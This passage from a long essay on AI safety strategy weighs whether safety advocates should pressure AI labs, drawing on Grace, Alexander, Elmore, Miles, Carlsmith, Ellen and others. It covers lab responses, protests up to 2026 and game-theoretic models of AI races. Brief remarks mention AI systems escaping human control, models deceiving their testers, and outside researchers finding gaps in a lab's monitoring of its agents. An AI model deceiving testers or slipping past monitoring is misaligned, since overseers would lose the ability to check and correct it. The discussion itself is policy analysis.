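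This seems right about the community as a whole, which had never promised the labs its silence, but less clearly right about particular people. A safety researcher who accepts early access to a model on condition of keeping its details private would break a promise by giving those details to a protest group. Perhaps the danger would justify that. But most of what people wanted to do about the labs, such as writing to a legislator or telling a friend not to take a job, didn't break any agreement.

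Grace accepted that the labs might still react badly, but asked people to describe that risk accurately. Saying "we shouldn't defect" to mean "we might get punished" presents a prediction about what powerful people will do as a moral rule, which turns ordinary morality against the side asking for caution. She compared it to calling every evening out with friends "cheating on my partner", after which the partner might reasonably start to object to evenings that are innocent.

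Alexander might answer that "defect" is only a label for a move in game theory. But he also wrote of "betraying" the labs, which is not a technical term. Her distinction doesn't reduce the harm a campaign could have done. If OpenAI would have shut out every safety researcher in response, it would have done so whatever the campaign was called. The distinction does, however, replace a question about loyalty with one about consequences, which people can investigate.

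Grace's last reply was that people who worried that asking for regulation might harm "our" relations with the labs were strategising for the AI safety community as though nobody else existed. Most people in the world are outside that community, she argued, and have just as much to lose. Even if it were a betrayal for a safety researcher to campaign against DeepMind, it would hardly be one for a trade unionist or a bishop who had never met anyone there. Grace thought it a huge oversight to give up on slowing AI because one small group was badly placed to do it. If anyone in the world had a good strategy, she wrote, then people who could talk to others probably had one too.

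She saw the same habit in how people talked about countries, with Americans assuming they could affect only America. She argued that if only fear of China keeps the United States from restraining AI, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down, and somebody could suggest this to people there. She had just written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia for her survey, and perhaps a hundred had answered. It had felt much like writing to Americans. Getting researchers to answer a survey is much easier than changing a government's policy, and she admitted she was pretty ignorant about what would work in any particular country.

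This reply is weak because a lab may not care about formal membership. If safety researchers brief the bishop and their usual funders pay for the campaign, the lab will notice the connection. People in government might notice it too. A commenter on lc's post described a plan to become the experts whom officials turn to in a crisis, when officials will accept drastic measures. The commenter thought officials would trust those experts less if they had earlier made trouble with grassroots campaigns. Outsiders can protect the alliance only if they have their own money and their own reasons for campaigning.

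### How the labs treated their critics

Some effective altruists were losing patience with their lab allies by early 2023. One reader, replying to Akash in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, wrote that the movement might have to "set aside our all-too-close ties to the AI industry". The reader argued that if AGI could end the world, the real danger was OpenAI, DeepMind and the other companies that weren't taking that risk seriously, and that people should treat them accordingly.

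The first large test came that March. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter that asked every lab to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky wrote in Time that this did not go nearly far enough and proposed an international ban on large training runs. A reporter raised the subject at a White House press briefing. If criticism on this scale was going to make the labs break off relations, some sign of it would probably have appeared in the following months.

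The labs did not pause after the letter, but they maintained relations and gave more access and cooperation than before. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Two months later he signed the statement on extinction, as did Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team for aligning superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US government's AI Safety Institute test major new models before release.

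OpenAI's new team lasted less than a year. The company dissolved it in May 2024 after both of its leaders had left, one of whom, Jan Leike, said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The team's end resembles the loss Alexander feared, but Leike blamed the company's priorities and did not mention outside critics. An event closer to the betrayal Alexander described came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board, which included two members with ties to effective altruism, dismissed Altman. He returned within five days, and both of those members left the board. That was a fight inside the company over who controlled it, so it provides little evidence of how a lab would respond to a protest or a bill.

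Conflict became more open in 2024 over a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored the bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies urged the governor to sign it, but he vetoed it. The bill divided the companies, although all of them had been expected to resent it.

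The incidents that look most like retaliation happened in 2025. While defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, a small group that had sponsored SB 1047 and was then working on a successor bill. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, reported a similarly broad demand. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that the company had good reason to ask who was funding its critics. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

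The same summer, a political committee called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favoured strict AI laws. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI.

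| Alexander's fear | What happened |
|---|---|
| Labs cut safety teams | OpenAI created one after the 2023 letter and dissolved it ten months later, after its leaders left |
| Labs withdraw access | OpenAI and Anthropic extended it to a government tester in 2024 |
| Labs stop helping with rules | They split: Anthropic largely came round to SB 1047, OpenAI fought it |
| Friendly labs suffer most | OpenAI, one of the three, became the critics' most aggressive opponent in court |

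The letter did not necessarily make the labs more cooperative. ChatGPT had come out four months before it, and by the spring of 2023 governments were taking an interest in AI anyway, so the labs had good reason to look responsible. OpenAI may already have been planning its alignment team. The order of events also doesn't show that OpenAI sent the subpoenas because the nonprofits wanted to slow AI. Some of them were also trying to stop the company from changing its nonprofit structure, and Encode had filed a brief in the Musk case, so OpenAI would have had a motive to go after them even if they had thought AI was perfectly safe.

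A larger difficulty is that the community never went to war with the labs, so Alexander's prediction of what would happen if it did was never tested. Most members stayed on good terms with the labs, and many kept working there. The labs may have remained friendly because so few people attacked them. Alexander's prediction about recruits is even harder to check, since that would require knowing how many students decided against safety research because they disliked the activists.

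Thousands of people, many of them well-known researchers, publicly called for slowing AI in March 2023, and the safety teams were still there in the summer. This counts against a cruder version of the fear, that any such call would end the alliance. People involved in legislation and lawsuits received the harshest treatment. Encode and Bores were asking for fairly moderate laws, much milder than a pause, so the prospect of binding rules seems to have provoked the companies and their investors. If so, politeness offers less protection than Byrnes hoped, because the labs and their backers will resist an effective law no matter who proposes it.

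### The quarrel over enmity

The worry about making enemies persisted in 2026 but had broadened. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a post from that year, warns that people who think they must destroy each other to reach their goals are more likely to try, and that some activists were encouraging AI leaders and politicians to think this way. It says little about losing access or recruits. The post distinguishes enmity from conflict, in which two parties may still be looking for an arrangement that suits both, something enemies generally don't do.

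The main example is a public message from Yudkowsky to Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, warning him that the heads of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could. This is a reversal, because in 2022 Grace had cited Yudkowsky, along with Byrnes, as someone who worried that spreading fear of AI would alienate the top labs. The 2026 post expressed surprise that hardly anyone had asked him whether it was helpful to set military leaders against AI developers.

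Several readers disagreed with *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*. One argued that enmity is often one-sided, and that if A already treats B as an enemy, B may be worse off for failing to notice. Applied to the labs, this would mean the community had been too trusting and a warning only corrects the mistake. Another reader added that retaliation can get the stronger party to negotiate by giving it something to lose. Alexander advised the opposite because he valued what the labs gave as allies, whereas this reader's argument implies that the community would get more by being able to hurt them. Either could be right about a given lab, depending on whether it cooperates out of goodwill or out of caution.

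A third reader thought that people who won't call the labs enemies cannot expect anyone to believe they are as frightened as they say. Someone replied that calling researchers evil repels the ones who might have changed their minds, most of whom just assess the risk differently. Byrnes had given almost the same warning in 2022.

The most useful suggestion in the exchange was to tell a researcher that building superintelligence is a terrible thing to do without saying that they are the kind of person who does terrible things. A researcher who comes to see themselves that way may decide that they have nothing left to lose, and their friends may give up trying to talk them out of the work. One of the readers who had defended treating some people as enemies also offered to sit down with any capabilities researcher and kindly explain why they should stop. lc had asked for much the same thing four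 years earlier.

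## Hope of influence from inside

Many people in the AI risk community took jobs at the labs hoping to make them safer. This is one form of the inside game, which means seeking change through jobs, advice and private access to companies and officials, rather than through public pressure such as campaigns, protests and mass lobbying (the outside game). Critics lose this kind of influence over a lab if it shuts them out, which is partly why the community worried so much about losing its allies.

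The community also sought influence inside government, with some success. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits it with parts of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, a British institute that hired researchers from the labs to test new models, and testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

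### Four hopes

People who defend working at a lab often fail to distinguish four hopes. The most common is that safety staff will change the lab's decisions. Managers need little persuading to take free precautions, so this hope depends on them accepting precautions that would lose the lab money or its lead over a competitor. It also depends on the safety staff not adding more risk by speeding up AI than their advice removes.

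Another hope is that a careful lab will set an example. Dario Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which Anthropic binds itself to strict rules, its competitors feel they have to match them, and governments eventually turn the rules into law. Nobody will copy a lab that has fallen far behind, so the careful lab has to keep building more capable models. The hope also depends on competitors copying the lab's precautions as well as its products, and on the lab keeping to those precautions once they become expensive.

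Some researchers mainly wanted access to strong models because they thought it would improve their safety research. That makes sense if new dangers appear first in the newest models, and if findings from those models still hold for far more capable ones. The researchers also need permission to publish, since otherwise only one company learns from their work. People in the field disagreed about how much access helps, and it probably depends on the work. Someone studying whether a model deceives its testers needs access to that model, while a theorist may not need a model at all.

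Finally, an insider might be present at the decisive moment, when a lab is about to switch on a system that could escape human control. This assumes that there will be such a moment, that people will recognise it, that the insider will have enough authority to stop the launch, and that the company will not find someone else to go ahead.

Grace was particularly sceptical of this last hope. In "Safety from speed, clout from complicity", she granted that the reasons for doing capabilities research were all plausible, but thought most of them could go either way. The usual argument for AI risk is that superhuman agents will have unacceptable values and will act on them until they have destroyed humanity. If so, she wrote, the sentiments of the people who switch such machines on hardly matter, "so long as they still turn the machines on". She suspected that people generally overrate having someone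 who shares their values do a job. But she admitted that the world is messier than these models and that she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try".

The concession doesn't contradict the objection, because Grace was describing well-meaning insiders who go ahead anyway. Working inside a lab is only as useful as the power that comes with the position. An insider who can refuse, or whose research has already given the system better values, could make a great deal of difference.

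### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, answered a similar objection when he moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that sets out how its model, Claude, should think and behave. He acknowledged that most of the risk from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey such a document, in which case improving its wording would achieve little. He still thought the work worth trying, because a system might cause a disaster while following its instructions, just as King Midas was harmed by getting exactly what he wished for, and because the line between obeying and disobeying may be blurred in ways that matter.

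More generally, he argued that labs are unusually well placed to show how to test for danger, publish credible evidence when they find it, and support regulation. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefit outweighed the harm it did by intensifying the race and bringing powerful AI closer. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he was less sure that the company was beneficial overall than he would have liked. He did not think his decision depended on that judgment, because he knew people doing good safety work at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful overall.

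Carlsmith agreed that restraining AI development was extremely important, but he didn't accept that everyone should work on it, or that it is always best to do so from outside the labs. A pause gives time for safety research, and somebody has to do that research. A lab can also help bring about restraint by reporting danger honestly.

He acknowledged the drawbacks. Anthropic already employed a large share of the community's talent, which encourages groupthink and discourages criticism of the company, and he accepted that he was adding to the problem. He worried that colleagues and financial interests would distort his views. He had negotiated the right to publish without approval on anything except his work at Anthropic, and considered losing that freedom a strong reason to leave. He also feared that outsiders would take his move as an endorsement. He was substantially more worried about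 misaligned AI than he believed most of Anthropic's staff and leaders were, and he thought he might have pushed harder for regulation than the company had.

This argument defends one appointment carefully, but it is a much weaker defence of the whole practice. Each new employee can truthfully reason that one more person adds little to the concentration of talent, but the concentration still grows as more people join. Carlsmith's comparison with a world without Anthropic also requires a guess about who would have taken its place.

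### Elmore's case for the outside game

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, had come to AI from animal welfare and was organising protests for a pause. In September 2023 she argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the AI risk community was using only half of the available methods. She attributed this to history and to the community's preference for technical work. Until ChatGPT, most people dismissed AI risk as science fiction, and the only way to make progress was to persuade a few experts and officials in private. In an August 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, 76% of American adults worried about extinction from machine intelligence and 82% wanted AI development to go slowly and deliberately.

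Elmore used animal welfare to show how negotiation and public pressure can help each other. The Humane League, a charity that negotiates with food companies, also holds protests, and more radical groups have broken into farms at night to film the conditions there. A food company is more willing to promise reforms to the moderate group when the alternative is dealing with the radical one. The Good Food Institute could praise the meat producer Tyson for investing in a start-up growing meat from cells while the Humane League was attacking Tyson on social media. Elmore wanted AI safety to have the same range of approaches. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, depended at the time on the labs' goodwill for access to those models. She thought that with enough public pressure, the labs might beg ARC to test their models.

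She also thought that the inside game confused the public. Most people do not expect someone to protect them from a dangerous technology by helping to build it, and they may conclude that the warnings are insincere or that the companies want to write their own rules. A demand to pause AI is much easier to understand. It puts the burden on companies to show that a system is safe before they build it.

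Elmore predicted that if nothing changed, the community would keep adopting strategies that helped the labs and would get little of the influence it hoped for in return. She wrote that the labs did not need the community and had little reason beyond "beneficence" to do what it wanted. She conceded that advocacy could turn AI risk into a party-political issue. In her nightmare scenario, Donald Trump announces that he wants to pause AI, and overnight his opponents come to see a pause as unsavoury. But she expected AI to become political whatever the community did.

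Elmore's historical examples were the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the prohibition of alcohol in the United States. All three campaigns won, so they show that advocacy can work but not how often it does. She admitted that it is hard to prove what caused a social change. The comparison with animal welfare is also limited, because a supermarket can switch to cage-free eggs and go on selling eggs, while an indefinite pause would stop a lab from doing what its investors are paying for. The lab would have much more reason to resist, and moderate activists would have less to offer it as a compromise. Elmore's argument is stronger for testing requirements, which a lab can meet while staying in business.

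### Miles's reservations

Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, went with Elmore to a protest outside Meta's San Francisco building on 29 September 2023. His sign read "Careful Now" because he could think of little else that was short enough and that he fully endorsed. The two then discussed advocacy in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, which the LessWrong user jacobjacob arranged and published in October.

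Miles saw at least a 20% chance that any particular policy would make things worse, so shouting for one felt almost dishonest to him. By the end he was more or less convinced that pausing was better than not pausing, but he was not convinced that campaigning for a pause would improve the world, because political actions so often have the opposite of their intended effect. Elmore mentioned that one of her co-organisers was surer about the campaign than about the pause.

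He also disliked mixing AGI with complaints about technology in general. He thought most technology, including most AI, gives people more of what they want and turns out well. AGI worried him because it might achieve its own goals instead of theirs. If an activist also objects to job losses and biased algorithms, opponents will answer whichever argument is weakest. Elmore replied that the extra arguments may do no harm in a campaign, since there are many reasons to pause.

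Part of his reluctance was temperamental. He compared careful reasoning to making semiconductors in a clean room, and political argument to mud wrestling. He feared that people who simplify a claim to win an argument will forget why they simplified it and come to believe the simple version. Elmore thought people could move between careful reasoning and political argument, and that rationalists were often paranoid about contamination. She defended "Pause AI" as a slogan that was less specific than a policy paper but no less true.

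Miles also doubted that activists matter as much as inventors. He suggested that reliable contraception may have done more for women than campaigning for their rights, and that cheap clean energy may do more for the climate than protest. Elmore largely agreed about history in general but thought this case was unusual, because the question was whether advocacy could delay one technology until people had learned how to make it safe.

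Despite his reservations, Miles was harsh about people who kept quiet to protect their position. When Elmore said that some feared for their job prospects or thought the labs would dislike the protests, he called it "straightforward cowardice". He conceded that there might be a case for staying inside and waiting for the right moment, but it seemed to him like an excuse people had thought of afterwards. He also doubted that researchers were counting on being at the keyboard when AGI arrived. He thought their work would matter mostly through the other people who understood it, so it baffled him that they put so little effort into explaining it. Elmore did not make him want to become an activist, but he did want somebody to do it.

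### What insiders achieved

OpenAI's board had more formal power than any safety researcher could expect to have. It governed a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity rather than to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. When four of its six members did so in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. The board could do little with its legal right to remove Altman without the support of the employees who built the models and of Microsoft, which supplied the computers.

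OpenAI's board may not have fired Altman over safety. The directors said only that he had not been consistently candid with them. According to OpenAI's summary of a law firm's review, the cause was a breakdown of trust, and the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Their failure to keep him out is still a reason to doubt that a refusal at the decisive moment would work, because a board that wanted to stop a dangerous launch would need the same staff and the same supplier of computing power to accept its decision.

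OpenAI's short-lived Superalignment team, which worked on aligning superintelligence, is a clearer test of whether a company gives safety staff what it promised them. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything close to the promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike, who co-led the team, wrote as he resigned that it had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for computing power.

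When US senators later asked about the promise, OpenAI replied that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company. The original announcement partly supports this, since it said that many teams would contribute. It also gave OpenAI until 2027 to use the computing power, and a fifth of what the company had in 2023 became a smaller share of its resources every year. OpenAI may therefore keep its promise as worded, but that did not help the team announced in the same statement.

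Anthropic had some early success in setting an example. In September 2023 it published its responsible scaling policy, which set out a series of danger levels with stricter precautions at each one. OpenAI issued a comparable framework that December, and DeepMind followed in May 2024. Amodei had hoped for this kind of copying, though the British government had also asked the labs for such policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

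The policies became easier to satisfy as the models improved. Anthropic had originally promised to define its fourth danger level by the time it built a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level precautions and no published definition of the fourth, explaining that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the earlier commitment. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping while others raced ahead wouldn't have helped anyone.

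Kaplan may have been right about that, but the reversal fits poorly with the idea of a race to the top, because a company cannot do much to lead its competitors with a promise it keeps only while they make the same one. Publishing the policies was still useful, because outsiders could compare each version with the last and notice what was missing.

The best recent evidence for the value of access comes from people who were not employees. In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that outside researchers with deep access to OpenAI had found gaps in how the company monitored its own AI agents. Protesters outside the company could not have seen these gaps, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. But the researchers needed OpenAI's permission, and closing a monitoring gap is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a model.

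### Ellen's charge against Anthropic's founders

Remmelt Ellen, who had helped run the AI Safety Camp training programme, thought that trying to influence AI labs from inside had done harm. In a 2025 essay he called the researchers who founded Anthropic "moderate accelerationists". He judged them by their own original claim to put safety first, and warned readers that his analysis was not balanced.

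His most important evidence comes from their time at OpenAI, which the journalist Karen Hao described in a book. Amodei had teamed up with the builders of OpenAI's first language models because he wanted a model good enough to discuss human values with people. He recognised that larger models could be more dangerous, and concluded that OpenAI should scale them up as fast as possible but hold back the release, so that it could use its lead to make them safe. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers elsewhere thought a few dozen was a lot. Some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach, but Amodei got his way and soon became a vice-president.

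OpenAI then began selling access to GPT-3, which Amodei had apparently not intended, and his team published papers explaining how larger models improve. Researchers at Google, DeepMind and Meta asked their managers for the means to build something similar. Ellen guessed that without OpenAI a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. He pointed out that Google, which had invented the underlying technique, did not fully commit until ChatGPT frightened its executives.

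If Hao's account is accurate, Amodei, a safety-minded insider, changed a decision at OpenAI, leading it to build a much larger model sooner. He wanted the lab to get ahead because he believed a careful lab with a lead would be able to wait. The plan failed when other people at OpenAI decided not to wait. His case is an exception to the assumption, common among defenders of working inside labs, that insiders will use their influence to slow development.

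Ellen argued that the pattern continued at Anthropic, and he accused the company of weakening California's SB 1047 before giving the bill lukewarm support. He also had doubts about Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to choose most of the board with the public's long-term interests in mind. Its trustees had appointed two technology executives known for growing companies.

An Anthropic employee who had joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. He still considered his job an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well. Before joining, he had written down conditions under which he would resign, and he later added a severe or wilful violation of the responsible scaling policy. Another reader asked why the 2026 rewrite did not count as such a violation. The reader suggested that if a company can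 change its rules through the procedure those rules set out, it is hard to see what an employee could ever call a violation.

Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, thought the founders would have found the money anyway, perhaps on better terms. He did not think the world would obviously have been better if he had declined to invest. Ellen's critics have a point that nobody can know how the years from 2018 to 2022 would have gone without Amodei, and Google's researchers were already pressing for larger models. But the same uncertainty applies to the claim that Anthropic has made the world safer.

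### The growth of the protests

In the autumn of 2023, the movement to put pressure on AI labs from outside was tiny. Supporters advertised a protest on 21 October as the largest ever held over AI safety, and Elmore was finding the work lonely. At the Meta protest, she had demanded that the company not release its models for anyone to download. She had thought this message was simple, but critics on Twitter still interpreted it as racist. Dozens of people gave her advice on how to run a better protest, but none offered to run one.

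By late 2025 a few activists had turned to harsher methods. Transformer reported that Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and that others held hunger strikes in the San Francisco Bay Area and India. Trazzi had been to a brief protest by the campaign group PauseAI and decided that a company would feel pressure only if someone came back every day and was "actually annoying". Protests were often still very small. Elmore, who by then led PauseAI's American branch, said that people who really understood AI safety tended not to like protesting.

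Some observers thought serious safety organisations should stay away from popular campaigns. The writer Anton Leicht warned that such a campaign would associate them with people the public regarded as crackpots. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thought a radical wing could help or harm. Insulate Britain made itself very unpopular by blocking roads, but according to her organisation's research it drew attention to home insulation, and moderate groups were then able to win policy changes. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK took hope from the British campaign against slavery, in which a few organisers combined lobbying with mass support. That campaign took twenty years to end the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery itself, which would be too slow for someone who expects AGI within five years.

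Protests became more frequent in the autumn of 2026, and a few of them were much larger. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people outside a software conference on 17 September. A rally at OpenAI's offices on 20 October was no bigger, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), but it was part of a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses. More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its stock market debut in November to call for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026) reports. Two days later, PauseAI drew around 1,000 people to what it described as its largest rally so far, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), which also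 covers a march of several hundred people through London on 5 December.

A thousand people is a small crowd for a cause that most Americans tell pollsters they sympathise with. The change in who organises the protests is more striking than the turnout. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had founded Irreplaceable, the group behind the October walkout, only two months earlier. Extinction Rebellion, an environmental movement, organised the London march with a group called Pull the Plug UK. Grace had said in 2022 that people outside the AI safety community could try to slow AI even if those inside it felt unable to, and by 2026 some outsiders were trying.

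They did not always want the same thing. Outside OpenAI, some signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and the marchers in London also objected to data centres' energy use. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who had moved into AI safety, had said that the two sides could not agree on the facts about data centres' water use. Miles might have been less troubled by this, since he had complained in 2023 that the movement was too small to have proper factions and had wished for a separate group of proud Luddites he could argue with in public.

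## Fear that less careful developers would win

In 2022 Alexander warned against campaigns targeting the AI labs, partly because the community might lose its friends there. He also argued that a campaign would mostly slow the labs that listened. If their leaders changed their minds, or enough of their employees complained and quit, the lead would pass to the companies just behind them. He named Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety. In the autumn of 2026 protesters gathered outside OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three companies he had thought most capable of feeling shame.

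The fear rested on what people in AI policy call a race dynamic, in which several companies or governments compete to reach AGI first. Each does the basic safety work its product needs to function, but has little time for longer-term or more theoretical problems. Alexander found it much more pleasant to imagine a single team with a clear lead, which could study safety at its own pace and hold a system back until it was confident. He therefore wanted the leading teams to stay in the lead.

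He asked his readers whether they would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook built it in 2044. He expected OpenAI to try whatever half-baked alignment methods existed by then, even if they took some extra time and money, whereas Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about existential risk "irresponsible". A law that slowed every American company would keep Facebook from overtaking OpenAI but would not slow China, so he added a third possibility, in which China built superintelligence in 2048.

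Alexander said that he had made the dates up. He conceded that the real ones might be 2030 and 2060, and that the extra thirty years might bring a revolution in alignment so large that even sceptics would pay attention. The argument therefore depends on how much time a campaign would gain and how much safer the leading developer is than the one that would replace it. On the second point, Grace argued that a team that cares about safety does not help the world by winning if it has no way to make its system safe enough for people to survive.

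### Grace's three games

Grace thought that people who talked about an arms race had not looked carefully at which game they were playing. She wrote that in game theory, an arms race is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by arming, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither armed. With two players, Alice and Bob, building weapons costs one unit, and whoever ends a round with more weapons takes everything the other has, which is worth ten units.

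Grace's second game, the suicide race, has no prize. If anyone builds, both players lose their ten units, and anyone who built also loses the cost of building. She then combined this game with the arms race into a "safety-or-suicide race", in which building destroys everything only some of the time. If the world survives, the players get the arms race payoffs. She set the chance of doom at 50%, so each payoff is the average of those in the other two games.

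The table gives Alice's payoffs. Bob's are the same with the names swapped.

| Bob | Alice | Arms race | Suicide race | Safety-or-suicide race (50% doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstains | Abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstains | Builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Builds | Abstains | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Builds | Builds | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race Alice should always build, since she gets 9 instead of 0 if Bob abstains and loses 1 instead of 10 if he builds. In the suicide race she should never build. If Bob builds, she loses everything anyway, and building her own machine would only add its cost. At a 50% chance of doom she should do whatever Bob does, since she would lose 1 by building if he abstains, and 10 instead of 6 by abstaining if he builds.

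Grace noted that the last game turns into an arms race when doom is very unlikely and into a suicide race when it is very likely. She didn't give the thresholds, but they can be calculated from her payoffs. Let *p* be the chance of doom. A lone builder loses 1 by building, then wins 10 with probability 1 − *p* or loses another 10 with probability *p*, for an expected payoff of 9 − 20*p*. If both build, each has an expected payoff of −1 − 10*p*. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10 whether the result is conquest or doom.

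| Chance of doom | Alice's best move if Bob abstains | Alice's best move if Bob builds | Nearest game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | Build | Build | Arms race |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | Abstain | Build | Match the other player |
| Above 0.9 | Abstain | Abstain | Suicide race |

In the middle range, Alice may have to choose without knowing what Bob will do. With the same payoffs and a 50% chance of doom, she should build if she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that he will. At a 60% chance of doom, she should build if she thinks he is more likely than not to do so. A fairly small suspicion can therefore start a race that both wanted to avoid. Grace recommended doing nothing only in combination with talking to the other player.

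Most estimates of the danger are also well below 45%. The typical researcher in Grace's survey gave 5–10%, and Ord gave about 10%. With these payoffs, anyone who believes such figures is in an ordinary arms race. But Grace had warned that the payoffs were invented, and that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building an AI. If each player's payoff for extinction were −100 instead of −10, a lone builder would break even at a risk of about 8%, which is within the range her survey respondents gave.

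The threshold of 0.9 does not depend on how bad extinction is, because the game assumes that one builder is as dangerous as two, so Alice cannot make the world safer by abstaining once Bob builds. That assumption seems wrong for AI. Two labs racing each other are probably more dangerous than one lab alone, and a lab that stops racing can spend its effort on safety research that helps the other.

### The spreadsheet

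Grace's friends argued that joining the suicide race could make sense. There might be a small chance of surviving unaligned AI, they said, and with the whole future at stake, it was worth racing for a slightly better result in that case. She asked whether working on safety would be better, since it would help everyone. They replied that the other side might not use their research and probably had worse values. After a few more exchanges, she made a spreadsheet to work through the argument, and readers could copy and alter it.

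In her main model, two players each divide their effort between safety and capabilities. The more a player invests in capabilities relative to the other, the more likely they are to build AGI first. Each player's total safety is their own safety investment plus a fraction of the other's. The winner's system then produces a range of possible futures, which are better or worse depending on how safe the system is and how foolish its owner is. In a second version, the amount of safety work is fixed in advance and the players choose how fast to go.

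She chose an example that sounds like a case for racing. In her example, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, in which somebody uses it to fix their values in place permanently. Alice would always handle AGI well. Bob has a 5% chance of picking an actively bad version of the mediocre future, and a 5% chance of ending up with something bad even if his AGI is aligned. Bob is putting everything into capabilities. Alice has a 50% chance of being first if she does the same, and no chance if she puts everything into safety. Half of her safety work carries over to Bob.

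Alice should still put everything into safety because, according to Grace, she can get Bob halfway to full safety, and that is worth more than her lost chance of winning. If Alice only races, each player wins half the time, always with an unaligned system. If she works only on safety, Bob always wins, but his system is aligned half the time (taking "halfway to full safety" as an even chance). In both cases there is a 50% chance that the world gets an unaligned system from Bob. In the other 50%, the world gets Alice's unaligned system if she races, or Bob's aligned one if she works on safety.

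On a scale from 0 (doom) to 1 (utopia), Grace's figures make Alice's unaligned system worth about 0.86 and Bob's aligned system about 0.95, assuming that an unaligned system that does neither kind of harm turns out as well as an aligned one. Even if only a fifth of Alice's safety work helped Bob, she would do better to put all her effort into safety than all of it into racing. But racing would be better if Bob's chance of spoiling an aligned future were above about 13%, instead of 5%. The example favors safety largely because Bob would rule the universe nearly as well as Alice.

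Grace said that the models probably weren't very good. She claimed only that they are better than the intuition that one must race, and that it is far from obvious whether a player should speed up or slow down. The calculation above supports her, but somebody with a low enough opinion of Bob can use the same spreadsheet to justify racing him.

### Misjudged risks and foreign values

In her games, both players know the chance of doom and agree about it. Suppose instead that Alice thinks it is 60% and Bob thinks it is 5%. Bob will build regardless of what Alice does, so her best reply is to build too, although she expects the result to be worse than if neither had built. Yudkowsky thought this described the real world. He wrote in April 2022 that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

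Grace thought that doing nothing might make no sense against an opponent known to be mistaken and already racing, but that one could try telling the opponent about the mistake. She suspected that people half expect an enemy to prefer false beliefs because these help it race, an assumption that feels realistic but violates game theory. The heads of the leading labs, however, signed the statement on extinction in May 2023 and continued to build AI. A developer that understands the risk may still race if it expects the others to, as a player would in the middle range of Grace's game.

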